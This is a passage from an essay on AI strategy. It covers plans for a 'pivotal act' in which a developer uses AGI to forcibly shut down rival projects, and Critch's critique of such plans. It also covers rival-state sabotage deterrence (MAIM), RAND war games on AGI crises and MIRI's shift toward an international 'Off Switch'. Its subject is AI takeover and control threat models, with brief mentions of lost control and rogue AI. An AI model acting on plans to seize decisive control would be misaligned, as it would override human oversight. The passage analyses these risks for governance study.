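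Hubinger also described how the same inventions could help by giving their owners a decisive advantage, which the owners could use to invest heavily in aligning other kinds of AI. Developers could also have the STEM AI work mainly on technologies that might help with alignment, such as brain emulation, though Hubinger was unsure how much difference this would make. Under Yudkowsky's plan, the operators would carry out a single act and not sell the inventions. The danger then depends on whether they could keep a method worth billions of dollars away from spies, investors and their own former employees.

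### What the intention does to others

People may react to plans for a pivotal act years before anyone has an AI that could perform one. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch considered a developer that plans to use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. It would have to hire people willing to be hostile toward the rest of the world. Critch expected them to distrust outside partners and, as the team grew, one another. Once they had a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them.

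The competitors would probably hear about the plan, perhaps from former employees. They would fear for their property and even their physical safety, in case an attack on their hardware went wrong. Critch thought this fear would make them race harder and take more risks with their own AI, so the intention alone could make a catastrophe more likely.

Critch agreed that AGI could cause human extinction and that the world can't let unsafe projects run indefinitely. He rejected the conclusion that the first developer to succeed must destroy the others' hardware. He argued that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities on the way to AGI, and that it can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not taken the danger seriously, who can then help regulate the technology. He also favored developing ways to disable hardware in an emergency, as long as AGI developers were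 not the ones planning to build them.

One commenter replied that people who discuss pivotal acts usually picture a world in which most organizations aren't worried about AI. Telling these people that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they can't make the United Nations care. The commenter thought these people were more pessimistic than Critch about persuading governments, rather than committing a fallacy. Other critics worried that treating pivotal acts as too villainous to discuss would make people hide their real views.

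Another commenter described a trade-off in which having less technical ability means needing more political ability, and vice versa. Someone who could build a safe superintelligence in a basement would need no political ability, and someone who ruled the whole world would need no technical ability, but realistic plans need some of each. Critch liked this framing. A behaviorist AI supplies only technical ability, so its operators have to be unusually good at politics or have an extraordinary technological lead. The commenter also supported limiting AI, comparing it to a phone app that should have only the permissions it needs.

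Critch's sequel, *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes spreading the work across many institutions. Its example is an "AI immune system" in which states and companies make the internet much more secure and install devices that shut down any equipment running rogue AI. In a reply, Yudkowsky asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he talked about burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that vague plans sound gentler than they are. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to Yudkowsky's own preferred act, which he has not described.

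Another commenter on the sequel asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and detected a rogue AI in China or Russia. If it could fire on the suspect computers, a false alarm might mean an attack on a foreign country. Dividing the work among institutions would therefore leave more of the predicting to diplomats and officials, who already do it as part of their jobs, but would not reduce the total amount. Critch offered no data on how employees or rivals would behave, and noted that the leading AI companies did not appear to hold such intentions, so there was no real case to study.

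### How rival states might respond

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies a similar argument to governments. It considers a proposal for a US "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence and gain a lasting monopoly on it. Satellites could easily spot the facility, which would be vulnerable to attack. China would not wait for the project to succeed, and would also have reason to fear its failure, since the United States might lose control of the AI. The strategy instead relies on mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which any state that bids for dominance can expect rivals to sabotage the attempt through covert action, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks.

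A rough calculation explains why good intentions would not protect a pivotal act. Let p be the probability, in a rival's opinion, that a project will succeed in dominating the world, L the loss the rival would then suffer, and C the cost of attacking first. If an attack would reliably stop the project, the rival has a reason to attack when

p × L > C

If L is 100 and C is 20, a rival that puts p at 30% would attack, and one that puts it at 10% would not. The operators might know that they only want to melt some chips and then retire, but the rival would act on its own beliefs about them. An AI that knows only engineering would not necessarily reassure rivals, because they would be worried about weapons.

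The standoff also has weaknesses. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI projects may become very hard to sabotage, partly because AI could improve surveillance. Deterrence would then depend entirely on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a narrow margin for security at the main projects, which has to be strong enough to keep AI from terrorists and other groups but weak enough for rival states to observe and sabotage one another.

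*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a US-led project prepare for a nuclear-armed adversary to threaten military action, including nuclear strikes, if the adversary becomes convinced that the project is close to a decisive advantage. The plans should be about as detailed as those the United States kept for nuclear war between 1961 and 2003. These works are strategic forecasts that draw heavily on the Cold War, not observations of how states have treated such a project. Even so, an operator who ignored them would be assuming that several independent analyses of what rivals would do are wrong.

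### War games

Operators who want to predict governments without using an AI could learn from war games, in which people act as decision-makers in a crisis. RAND, a US research organization, runs a series called "Day After AGI". Rich Girven of RAND reported that in about a year the team ran 52 two-hour games based on nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 13 players per game. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders.

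*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes scenarios that each combine an acute crisis for US security or the economy with a sign that AI is about to transform the world. A simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion. Another report in the series (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, in which players acted as a committee of the most senior US security officials and had to recommend a response. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten games with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and starts a pandemic.

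*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026), by Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, reports on three similar exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty officials played Cabinet members facing a simulated AI-enabled crisis.

Such games are good at revealing which options officials think of, what information they ask for and where they disagree. If even one experienced group decides to attack a rival's data center, operators know that the idea is thinkable. Games are much worse at showing how likely a response is, and Girven gives their aim as preparedness, not prediction. If no group recommends force in n games, the highest probability of force that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, is the p that solves

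(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p is about 53% for four games and about 26% for ten. So even if all four Robot Insurgency groups had rejected force, a fifth might still have been more likely than not to choose it. The calculation also assumes that people behave in a two-hour game as they would in office, where a mistake could start a war.

The players in these exercises also represented US or European governments, but operators planning a pivotal act would need to know at least as much about China. An escaped virus gives governments a common enemy, whereas destroying every country's chips would make the operators the enemy. The operators could design games about their own plan, with experts on each major government, but every additional player might reveal it.

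### MIRI's turn toward an international agreement

MIRI, where researchers developed the case for a behaviorist AI, no longer focuses mainly on preparing a pivotal act. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It aimed to make it more likely that major governments would agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for such a halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

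In its research agenda, MIRI's governance team favors an international "Off Switch", meaning the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI development everywhere and to verify that countries comply. The team considers the threat of sabotage a less desirable situation, and asks what might help countries move from that situation to an Off Switch.

MIRI has also changed its wording. Yudkowsky's 2022 list originally said "There are no pivotal weak acts", but the edited version on MIRI's site replaces "acts" with "uses". The argument for a pivotal act remains. Bensinger had already written that people need either a pivotal act or some other way to pause AGI. An agreement would be one such way, and negotiators could predict one another without help from an AI.

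A lasting agreement would remove much of the urgency that makes a behaviorist AI's severe restriction seem worth accepting. But *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a treaty without verification would be ineffective, since each side would fear the other's secret work. Yudkowsky also warned that an agreement binding only the strongest actors would just gain time. Verification is easier while training a leading model requires many thousands of advanced chips, because a project of that size is hard to hide. If better algorithms reduced the number to a few hundred, inspectors would have to look for projects small enough to fit in an ordinary office building.
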